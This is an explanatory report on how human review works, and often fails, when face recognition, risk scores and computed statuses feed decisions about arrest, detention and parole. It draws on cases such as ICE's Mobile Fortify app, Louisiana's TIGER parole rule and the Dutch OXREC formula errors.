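# Human checks on algorithms that feed decisions about arrest and detention

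## The stages between an algorithm's output and a detention

Police forces, courts, prisons and immigration agencies use software to help them decide whom to look for, whom to hold and whom to release. The software may compare a face from a security camera with a gallery of photographs, score a defendant's record, or calculate from a prisoner's file when a sentence ends. Usually a person has to act on the result before it affects anyone, such as an officer who makes the arrest or a judge who signs the order. Lawyers and engineers call this a human in the loop. The stakes are highest when the consequence is a deprivation of liberty, which covers arrest, jail, prison, immigration detention and any other confinement that a person is not free to leave.

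Governments rely heavily on human oversight of algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend it for the public sector. He uses "oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a pretrial score's recommendation to release a defendant. He concluded that, according to most of the research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these documents expect. How far this general conclusion holds for arrest and detention depends largely on what the software produces, at which legal stage its output arrives, and what the person who receives it can do.

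### Four kinds of output

An output is whatever the algorithm hands to a person. It may be an identification, a risk score, an alert or a computed status.

An identification is a claim about who someone is. A detective runs a still from a shop's camera through a face search and gets back a list of candidates from old booking photographs, or a roadside camera reads a number plate that matches one on a list of stolen cars. The claim is already true or false, and in principle someone can check it, for example by finding out whether the man was in the shop that afternoon.

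Risk assessment tools are formulas that use facts about a person to score how likely they are to miss court or reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools in court, take two American ones as their main examples: the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors, and COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker publishes little about how it works. They note that most of these tools use fairly old statistical methods and no machine learning. Nobody can check a score on the day of the hearing, because what it predicts has not happened yet, and if the judge jails the defendant, nobody will learn whether he would have come back to court.

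An alert is a claim that something is happening now. For example, a school camera system might flag a dark object in a student's hand as a gun, or an ankle tag might report that its wearer has left his permitted area when the signal has only dropped. Alerts leave the least time for thought, and the people who receive them have good reason to act as if they were true.

A computed status is a claim about someone's legal position. A database might list a woman as having overstayed her visa because nobody entered the renewal. Prison software might miscount a man's credits and set his release date three weeks late. It is easy to mistake this kind of output for a plain record. Nobody would notice the release date error when it happens, because the man simply stays in prison.

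Each kind of algorithm produces false positives, people it wrongly matches, flags or scores as dangerous. The number depends partly on where someone sets the threshold. A risk tool produces a probability, and someone has to decide whether "high risk" begins at 20%, 35% or 45%. A lower threshold flags more people who would reoffend, but also more who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative because data cannot settle how many people it is acceptable to jail wrongly to prevent one crime.

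The number also depends on the base rate, which is the share of people examined who have the trait the system is looking for. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom ten are wanted. The system spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. This yields nine correct alerts and about a hundred false ones, so an officer who acts on every alert will stop the wrong person more than nine times in ten. Low base rates can also inflate accuracy figures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

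Scores can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. Of the people scored at 30%, about 30% should go on to do what the tool predicted. Very few validation studies report calibration. Even with perfect calibration, seven in ten people scored at 30% would not have done what the tool predicted, and there is no way to tell which people they are.

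### From suspicion to confinement

Several legal stages lie between an algorithm's output and a detention. At each stage, someone is supposed to establish a particular point before the case goes further. A stage works as a checkpoint if a named person has to decide whether that point has been established and can stop the case there. The names and order of the stages differ between countries, and police who arrest without a warrant skip one stage.

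| Stage | Who decides | What that person should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Investigator | That there is a reason to look into someone; the law sets little or no threshold |
| Stop | Officer on the spot | In US law, reasonable suspicion: specific facts that point to this person's involvement in a crime |
| Warrant | Judge, before the arrest | In US law, probable cause: enough evidence to make it fairly likely that this person committed the offence |
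| Arrest | Officer | Probable cause in the US; reasonable suspicion under the European Convention |
| First appearance | Judge | That the arrest had a sufficient basis |
| Detention hearing | Judge | That some specific risk, such as flight, justifies holding the person until trial |
| Later review | Court | That the grounds for detention are lawful and still hold |

The term "reasonable suspicion" can confuse readers who move between the two systems. For American police it is the lower standard, enough for a brief stop, but under the European Convention on Human Rights it is the standard for an arrest.

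Article 5 of that Convention forbids detention outside six listed situations, including imprisonment after conviction, arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence, and detention of a foreigner whom the state is trying to deport. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a case-law digest that the court's registry prepares and that does not bind the judges, explains that reasonable suspicion requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. An officer's good faith is not enough. The facts can fall well short of what a conviction or even a charge requires, because questioning after the arrest serves to confirm or dispel the suspicion.

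Two cases in the guide help show when evidence is enough to justify suspicion. In *Labita v. Italy* (2000), the judges held that uncorroborated hearsay from an anonymous informant could not justify a suspicion of mafia involvement. In a later case on organised crime, they accepted an anonymous witness whose statements were concrete and detailed. A bare candidate match from a face search is much like the informant's tip, and American police have already arrested the wrong people on the strength of such matches. The analogy is imperfect because testers can measure how often a face recognition system errs, which nobody can do for an informant. But it suggests why corroboration matters so much here, in the strict sense of evidence that supports an output and was not produced or selected using it.

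Article 5 also allows detention to prevent an offence, but the guide limits this to a concrete and specific offence, with a place, a time and victims. It rules out a general policy of detaining people whom the authorities perceive as dangerous. A risk score does not identify a place, time or victim, so it is hard to see how a score alone could justify preventive detention on this ground. A score fits more naturally at a later stage, when a suspicion already exists and a judge is deciding whether to release the person.

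Police must bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of an offence promptly before a judge. In a plain-language summary of Article 5, the Council of Europe stresses that this happens automatically, without the detainee having to apply, because someone the police have ill-treated, or who doesn't speak the language, may be unable to ask. The maximum delay is four days, and a shorter one can breach the rule if nothing prevented the police from moving faster. The judge must hear the person, weigh the circumstances for and against detention, and have the power to order release.

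At this first hearing, suspicion alone is no longer enough to justify detention. The authorities must also show one of four grounds accepted in the case law: that the accused will fail to appear, interfere with the course of justice, commit further offences, or cause public disorder. A score predicting missed court dates is relevant to the first ground, and a score predicting reoffending is relevant to the third. But the European Court of Human Rights rejects reasoning that is "abstract, general or stereotyped" and requires facts about the individual, a requirement that data on how often similar people reoffended or missed court can at best partly meet.

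The American rule is narrower and quicker. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down Florida procedures that let police hold someone for 30 days or more before a judge reviewed probable cause. The Court required a prompt determination but set no deadline. Riverside County in California then held its hearings within two days of arrest, excluding weekends and holidays, so a person could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Court voted five to four to set the limit at 48 hours, including weekends. Within that limit, the arrested person has to prove that a delay was unreasonable; after it, the government has to prove an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance.

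The Court gave postponing the hearing to gather more evidence to justify the arrest as one example of unreasonable delay. This is important for algorithmic leads because it means police may not jail a candidate from a face search and look for corroboration while he waits for his hearing. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought even 48 hours was far too long. He read the lower courts' experience as showing that no more than 24 hours were needed, and he objected that the majority was leaving "an utterly innocent person" in jail for administrative convenience.

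The American check comes sooner than the European one has to, but it is less thorough. *Gerstein* did not require an adversary hearing, so a magistrate can find probable cause without hearing from the suspect. A wrong match that looks convincing in a police statement could well survive, because a suspect who knows he was elsewhere has no constitutional right to contest it at that point. The 48-hour rule also covers only arrests without a warrant, so it adds no further check when a judge has already signed a warrant based on a match.

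Article 5 also has a gap, which affects people whom a computed status puts or keeps in detention. Only people held on suspicion of an offence or to prevent one get an automatic hearing. Immigration detainees and people serving sentences have a separate right to a speedy court decision on whether their detention is lawful, but they must start the proceedings themselves, so they first have to discover the error. Such errors long predate the software. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 5* page lists among recent cases *Nsingi v. Greece* (2024), in which the authorities confused a man with somebody else and detained him to serve that person's sentence.

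### When a suggestion has become the decision

Formally, a person can refuse at every one of these stages. Whether that person is really making the decision is a separate question, and often a legal one. Twenty of Green's 41 documents restrict only decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, so an agency can avoid the restriction by putting a clerk at the end of the process. Some lawmakers have tried to close this loophole. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use face recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review", though it is hard to determine what counts as "meaningful".

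The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). If that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence is called automation bias, and experimenters have found it even in experienced radiologists.

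The EDPS's policing example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS relies on observers' accounts and doesn't report how often officers departed from the score, so the case is better evidence that officers can come to defer to a tool than of how much they did so in Durham.

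A human reviewer may have little real say in a decision because they lack authority, information or time. An officer whose manual requires an arrest on every tag alarm has nothing to decide. Under *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to consider anything beyond the data that the algorithm used. Reviewers also need access to the file. The flag alone will not show that a misplaced comma made an ordinary sum look suspicious, or that an address field is empty because the address is protected. Time can also be short. An officer behind a car with a number-plate hit has perhaps a minute to decide how to approach the driver.

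Reviewers' willingness to depart from an output is harder to legislate for. The EDPS observes that they may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the output later proves correct. The AP adds that people find it difficult to set a judgment they cannot fully explain against a precise number. Its example is an interviewer who thinks a candidate is a poor leader but begins to doubt himself when he learns that the algorithm gave her a nine. A judge who sees a high-risk score is in much the same position, with more at stake if she releases the defendant and he commits a violent crime.

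The closest thing to a legal test for this comes from a dispute about a loan. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks scores that predict whether a consumer will repay. A woman called OQ in the judgment was refused a loan after a bad report and asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether calculating a score could itself be such a decision.

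Producing a score can itself count as an automated decision, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), if the party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, and on those facts the score played a "determining role". The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in the law. The scoring company would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally lacked the information to give one.

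Much of that carries over to a police force that buys its face search from a vendor, which can say that officers make the arrests even though they can't explain why the software ranked one man first. But the CJEU was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation in a case about consumer credit, and a separate directive with similar wording governs the police. The ruling also gives no way to measure strong reliance. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the judges took the finding of strong reliance from the German court's description of the facts.

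Rubber-stamping would be hard to measure. If reviewers agree with a system 95% of the time, they may be rubber-stamping it, or the system may be good and the reviewers careful. Only cases in which the output was wrong can show which is true. How much reviewers defer also seems to vary with the setting. American judges depart from risk scores often enough that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the tools' effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions modest at most so far.

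Anyone who designs or judges these safeguards can take the tasks roughly in the order a case unfolds. The agency first decides what each kind of output may trigger, and sets the system to test its own results and return nothing when they are weak. Investigators then look for independent evidence before an arrest. The next tasks concern the design of the reviewer's job, the judge's use of a risk score at a bail or detention hearing, and who answers for each stage. The detained person needs to know what role the software played and have a quick way to contest it. The last task is to measure whether the safeguards work.

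## Deciding what each output may trigger

Before an agency starts using a face search or a risk tool, it should write down what an officer may do in response to a result. A sensible rule depends on how often the result is right and how bad it would be to act on a wrong one. A few figures are enough to estimate how often the result is right. How bad an error would be is a value judgment, but arithmetic can show what judgment a given rule implies.

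### How often a face match is right

Suppose police have a still of a burglar and search a gallery of 10 million photographs. The numbers here are invented. The software compares the still with every photograph and returns each one that scores above a threshold. If it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons at that threshold, the search returns about ten false matches on average.

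Suppose also that the burglar's photograph is in the gallery half the time, and that the software finds it 90% of the time when it is there. The average search then returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true matches, alongside the ten false ones. Only 0.45 / 10.45, or about 4%, of the returned matches are correct, so if a detective arrested everyone on the list, about 96% of those arrested would be innocent.

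Showing only the top candidate would help somewhat, but even if the software ranked the burglar first whenever it found him, the top name would be right in at most 45% of searches. In nearly all the others, it would be an innocent lookalike's. The software cannot find a burglar whose picture isn't in the gallery, and police seldom know how often the picture is missing. About 7% of returned matches would be right if the burglar's picture were there 90% of the time, but fewer than 1% would be if it were there only 10% of the time.

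A stricter threshold changes the result much more. Suppose the police raise it until the software wrongly matches two people only once in 100 million comparisons, and it now finds 70% of the burglars who are in the gallery. The average search then yields 0.35 true matches and 0.1 false ones, so about 78% of matches are right. But the software misses more burglars and returns nothing in more than half of all searches. The 4% figure therefore applies only to one combination of gallery, threshold and crime, and nobody should quote it as the accuracy of face recognition in general.

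The same arithmetic shows how much corroboration adds. The original search had 0.45 true matches for every ten false ones. The detective then checks travel records and finds that one of the candidates was in the burgled street that night. If the burglar is certain to pass this check and one innocent candidate in a hundred would also pass, the expected number of innocent candidates falls from ten to 0.1. The chance that a candidate who passes is the burglar rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. This works only if the new fact has nothing to do with the candidate's face. A shopkeeper who says the candidate's photograph resembles the burglar adds much less, because the software chose everyone on the list for that resemblance.

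### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

Face recognition software often puts a percentage beside each candidate. Police in Florida arrested a man named Robert Dillon after a search rated him a 93% match. It is easy to mistake such a figure for a 93% chance that the police have the right person.

The software turns each face into a long list of numbers, measures how close two lists are, and converts the result to a scale the vendor chose. The score describes the resemblance between two photographs. It does not account for how many other photographs the software searched or whether the culprit was likely to be among them.

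Suppose someone steals a laptop from a locked office, and a search of 500 employees' badge pictures matches the same two photographs, again with a score of 93. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 500 pictures produces a false match only once in 2,000 searches, while each search of the big gallery produces ten. A match with the same score could therefore be very likely to be right in the office search and very unlikely to be right in the city search.

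Even a perfect match establishes only that a certain man is the one in the picture, not that he committed the crime. He may have been a customer who left before the theft. To estimate the probability of guilt from a similarity score, a detective would need the false match rate at that score, the size of the gallery, an estimate of how often culprits are in it, and evidence about what the person in the picture did.

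### How often a risk flag is right

A low base rate also makes a flag from a prediction tool less reliable. In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 5%, or 50 people, would commit a new offence if released. A tool flags 60% of those 50 and 20% of the 950 who would not offend, which is 30 people and 190 people. Of the 220 people flagged, only 30, or about 14%, would offend.

People with a flag have nearly three times the average risk, and fewer than 3% of the 780 people without one would offend. The flag could therefore be useful for deciding who gets a reminder call before a court date. It is a weak reason to jail anyone, since 86% of the people flagged would not have offended. If the base rate were 30% instead of 5%, the same tool would be right about 56% of the people it flagged. A tool that works tolerably in one court can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags in another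 court where fewer people offend.

Real tools are about as good as this invented one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. The area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. So the tools in the review would put such a pair in the wrong order between 27% and 36% of the time.

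The flag in the example has an AUC of 0.70, well inside the range that the 2021 review found for real tools. It ranks a pair correctly when it flags the offender and not the other person, which happens in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs. In another 44%, both people get the same result. These ties count as half, which adds 22% and brings the total to 70%.

Researchers like the AUC because it doesn't depend on where anyone sets the threshold. But it also doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it a poor guide to action. The flag's AUC is 0.70 whether 14% or 56% of flagged people would offend. A judge most needs to know how many of the people with this score in this court went on to commit the predicted act, and a vendor who advertises only an AUC hasn't told her.

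Sentencing tools look no better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and from 0.42 to 0.82 when small studies are included. An AUC below 0.5 means the tool ranked people worse than chance.

### How sure is sure enough

Decision theory offers a simple way to connect a probability with an action. Let p be the probability that a person will do the feared harm if released. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly detaining someone who would have done no harm, and C_FN the cost of wrongly releasing someone who then does it. (FP and FN stand for false positive and false negative.)

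If the judge detains, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she releases, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful detention and a wrongful release are equally bad, the risk threshold for detention is 0.5. William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take that to mean a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold becomes 10/11, or about 0.91. No pretrial tool with an AUC around 0.7 will put many people above that threshold.

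The formula is perhaps most useful for working backwards from a policy to the trade-off it implies. A court that jailed everyone with the invented risk flag would wrongly detain 190 people to stop 30 offences. To justify that by weighing the harms, it would have to regard one missed offence as more than six times as bad as one wrongful detention. That view might be defensible for murder, but it is much harder to defend when the "offence" is a missed court date. Arresting every candidate from the original face search implies a ratio of about 22 to 1.

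The legislature should set the ratio openly, and separately for different harms and lengths of detention, because it trades the liberty of some citizens against the safety of others. Otherwise, a vendor who decides where "high risk" begins or a manager who wants fewer alerts will set it implicitly. If individual judges set it, those who chose different ratios would treat identical defendants differently. Legislators may still choose a bad ratio. Voters hear about the released man who kills someone but rarely about the detained man who would have done nothing, so elected officials have reason to give little weight to needless detention.

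The whole approach also faces a serious legal objection, because detention law does not minimise expected harm. If the feared harm is large enough, the formula would justify locking someone up on a tiny probability. For a harm a thousand times worse than a wrongful detention, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow this. It gives people a right not to be detained without a listed ground and facts about the individual, whatever the result of the formula.

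The formula also includes only detention and outright release, whereas a judge may be able to order supervision, an electronic tag or a reminder service. In that case, p should be the risk that would remain under the mildest measure that works, which may be far lower than the score. The harm of a wrongful detention also varies too much to be captured by a single number. A night in a cell does less harm than a year in prison, which is partly why the law lets police arrest on much weaker evidence than it requires for a conviction.

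The agency should therefore use the threshold only to reject rules. It should drop any rule that makes sense only if a wrongful arrest hardly matters. A rule that passes this test must still satisfy the law.

### A table of permitted actions

An agency can write a short list of what each output allows. The list below applies the legal standards for each stage to the error rates above. No statute prescribes it, and its requirements are minimums that a careful agency might raise.

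| Action | Least evidence needed beyond a match, alert or computed status | What a risk score can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | None, provided that the output passed the system's own quality checks and an officer records it as an investigative lead | Nothing without a reported offence or other facts |
| Question someone who is free to leave | A check of the file for obvious errors, such as a wrong age or proof that the person was in prison that day | Nothing |
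| Stop someone | Specific facts linking this person to an offence; for a number plate alert, a look at the plate itself and a current entry on the list | Nothing |
| Arrest | Corroboration that links the person to the offence and, together with the output, meets the legal standard; for a computed status, the original document or order behind it | Nothing |
| Detain after a hearing | Everything needed for the arrest, plus individual facts showing a lawful ground for detention and a reason why no milder measure would do | One consideration among several, with its error rate stated |

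The right-hand column is mostly empty because a risk score is not evidence that anyone did anything. Studies of judges who use scores are relevant to how much weight to give the last cell in practice.

The European Union has made part of that column law. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. For example, police could not put a man under investigation because a model ranked him high based on his age, address, debts and nationality.

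The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In effect, the facts have to come before the software, as they do in the table. But as in older laws on automated decisions, the word "solely" could tempt an agency to add one weak fact to a profile and claim the exception. It is also debatable whether a simple points formula, like those many courts use, counts as an AI system under the Act.

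US federal law has no equivalent ban, and US agencies provide the clearest examples of what happens when an output triggers more than the table allows.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from the interior of the United States, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face and the app searches passport, visa and border photographs. Mother Jones (2026) reported that agents had used the app in the field since May 2025, and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, did not confirm this until January 2026. By then, agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

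DHS had a rule similar to those in the table. The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), organised by the privacy group EPIC, quotes the department's most recent known policy, under which face recognition may not be the "sole basis" for enforcement action. Mother Jones reported that DHS removed a policy on face recognition safeguards from its website in October 2025 and had not published a replacement.

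ICE appears to have adopted nearly the opposite rule. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Common Dreams reported that he added that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. Thompson opposes the programme and was relaying what officials told Congress, so the exact instructions to agents remain uncertain. If his account is right, ICE has reversed the usual order of evidence, because a birth certificate is the kind of independent document that ought to override a mistaken match.

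The app makes mistakes. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a border official's testimony that agents in Oregon scanned a detained woman twice and got two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, the two results could not both have been definitive.

In January 2026 agents surrounded Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, an American citizen who drives for Uber, in a car park at Minneapolis airport. He told Mother Jones that the agents' scanning app brought up a profile for someone called Ali. The agents tried another scan, could not identify him and left. DHS declined to answer questions about the incident. The agents may have found it easier to leave because Abdullahi was filming, a crowd had gathered, and he was not yet in custody.

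Two known errors in more than 100,000 uses don't establish an error rate, because few people learn what the app showed about them. DHS has not published a rate either. The size of the database gives some reason for concern. *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*, from Straight Arrow News, cites user manuals obtained by 404 Media that put it at more than 200 million images. If, hypothetically, one comparison in a million produced a false match, each scan would produce about 200 false matches. The app's real threshold must be far stricter than that for the app to be usable, but nobody outside DHS can calculate the expected number of false matches without the actual rate.

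A correct match identifies the person, but the agent also relies on the record attached to the face, which may be out of date. For example, a person who became a citizen years ago may still have an old immigration file. If matches were right 95% of the time, records were current 95% of the time, and the errors were unrelated, the agent would have both the right person and the right status only about 90% of the time.

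DHS calls the app a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". Agency officials also claim that it has sped up arrests and led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, which followed a Wall Street Journal report. The claim is plausible for some encounters, since an agent who would otherwise have taken someone in for questioning may let him go when the app finds his visa. But a rule that let agents use a match to release someone, but not to detain him, would preserve that benefit. The officials gave no figures for wrongful detentions with and without the app, so their claim can't be weighed against the known errors.

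In February 2026 Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge in Oregon, ordered a preliminary injunction in a case about immigration arrests without warrants. He found that ICE had probably made such arrests unlawfully, without properly assessing whether each person was likely to escape before agents could get a warrant. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony about Elite, a separate ICE app that maps people with an "immigration nexus", who could include lawful immigrants who had become citizens. Witnesses said Elite's leads were generally not accurate. In one operation officers ran the plate of a white van and decided that its registered owner was on a target list. The search had identified only the owner, but the officers treated it as identifying the driver and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

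Thompson has introduced a bill that would bar DHS from using mobile biometric apps such as Mobile Fortify outside ports of entry, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*. ICE, however, was still using Mobile Fortify in June 2026, and an internal document described a second app that would let potentially more than a thousand local police agencies check immigration status by scanning faces, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. Local officers would then also have to decide what a match permits, with less training in immigration law than ICE officers.

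### Louisiana's parole law

The scene at the airport suggests that agents using Mobile Fortify have some practical freedom to disbelieve the app. A 2024 Louisiana law took that freedom away from the state's parole board, which can now grant parole only to prisoners rated low-risk by a validated instrument that the corrections secretary has approved (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)*, 2024). Prisoners must also meet other conditions, including three years without a major disciplinary offence, but good conduct cannot make up for a moderate score.

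The instrument in use is TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). State officials and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant to identify which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training, so a high score was supposed to bring more help. One of its creators told ProPublica, which investigated the law with the local outlet Verite News, that TIGER was meant to slow the "revolving door" of people returning to prison.

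From 2018, the parole board used the score as one factor among many, and some members discounted it. In 2021 the board heard Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years on drug and gun charges and had a moderate score. A board member asked him whether his score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. His warden praised his work in prison. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

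Calvin Alexander had the same risk rating and a similar criminal history. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and he had taken the classes the board wanted. Two months before his hearing in 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. Most of the facts that go into the score, such as his age at first arrest and an old parole violation, were decades old, and nothing he had done in prison could change them.

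Allen's hearing brought out information that TIGER leaves out, and under the new law the board would not hear it. His success alone does not prove that the board was better than the score at picking people to release. About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population for parole.

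Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the bill, argued that hopeless applications were delaying prisoners who deserved release. The board could in principle reduce those delays by using a score to decide whose case to hear first. But the number of cases had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, and the board could set that order without a rule that cancels hearings.

Parole releases have since fallen sharply, though the score is only part of the reason. The board released 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before, and hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, according to a later analysis by ProPublica. On those figures, the fall in hearings accounts for about three quarters of the drop in releases, and a lower success rate at hearings accounts for the rest. The score rule reduces the number of hearings, but so do the longer disciplinary requirement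 and, according to the board's director, the end of a temporary surge created by a 2017 reform. Landry also appointed five of the seven board members, and a single no vote is now enough to deny parole.

Several legal scholars think the law may violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing a sentence, because it took the chance of parole from people already in prison. The policy was still in place in May 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara reported in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (2026) that Landry was asking for 688 more beds at the state's largest prison.

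### ICE's detention risk tool

An agency can also steer decisions by changing which results its software can give. Since 2013, ICE officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to hold someone during deportation proceedings. The officer answers dozens of questions about the person, and the program rates the risk of flight and the danger to the public. It originally had four possible results: release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

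In 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment tool. DHS confirmed the change in a statement that Defense One (2018) printed, and said it aligned the tool with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. Even a person who scored low for both flight and danger would no longer get a recommendation for release, so the risk calculation had almost no bearing on the tool's advice.

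It is less clear whether the tool lost its option to recommend bond. The Intercept (2020) reported, citing records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, that ICE had removed that option in 2015. But ICE said in 2018, in a statement quoted by Vice, that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility.

The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* records that an ICE spokesman pointed out that staff could override the tool. In the New York office, the override seems to have had little effect. A later complaint by the ACLU and others alleged that officers there treated a recommendation to detain as effectively binding.

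The best figures come from the same litigation. *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020), a federal court ruling in New York, sets out an analysis by David Hausman, a political scientist who gave evidence for the plaintiffs. He looked at people the tool had rated as low risk for both flight and danger. From January 2013 to early June 2017, the New York office detained about 53% of them without bond (465 of 874). From then until September 2019, it detained more than 96% (310 of 322).

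ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. Its deputy field director argued that officers still considered each case, that most of the people they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people were failing to appear at hearings nationally. A change in who was arrested could explain a rise in detention overall, but it explains the rise in the lowest risk group less well, because criminal history was already a factor in the tool's risk ratings. The judge granted a preliminary injunction against the alleged policy.

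The plaintiffs alleged that the New York office adopted a blanket detention policy at about the same time as the software edit. The figures can't separate the effects of the two, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the edit. Later events suggest that the office's policy mattered a great deal. In a March 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to make an individual decision about each person it arrested in the area, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. Yet Newsday reported that between then and February 2025, only 0.8% of cases ended in release and 0.4% in bond. A judge found that the office had made no meaningful changes and was not complying. The court placed ICE under continued monitoring until it complies, the plaintiffs' lawyers reported in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

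## Making the system test its outputs and stop

A list of permitted actions relies on the software calculating what its designers intended. An agency can build some of the checks on this into the system, so that it compares its results with known answers, withholds a score when the information about a case is too poor, and shuts down when its predictions stop matching events. The Dutch probation services used a risk tool without most of these checks for more than seven years, during which it never worked as intended.

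### The swapped formulas in OXREC

The three probation organisations in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and judges, and their advice can affect whether a suspect waits for trial in jail, what sentence he gets and whether he leaves prison early. Since 2018 their staff have used OXREC (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) when preparing this advice. They enter thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex, work and drug use, and OXREC estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. For any new offence, a risk under 30% counts as low and a risk above 50% as high.

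The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the probation services' program line by line. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026, describes three errors that had been in the program since its launch. OXREC has one formula for people who have been in prison and another for people who have not, and the program swapped them. This made prisoners' scores too low and everyone else's too high. The program also classed anyone who had served less than six months as a non-prisoner, but because the formulas were swapped, these people got the right one. The third error was a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571.

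To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, once with the model as its developers had published it and once as the probation services ran it. For the risk of any new offence, the category was too low in 14.4% of combinations and too high in 6.7%. The average underestimate was 4.9 percentage points and the average overestimate was 6.2, with some errors above 15. For the risk of violent offences, the category was wrong in about 6% of combinations.

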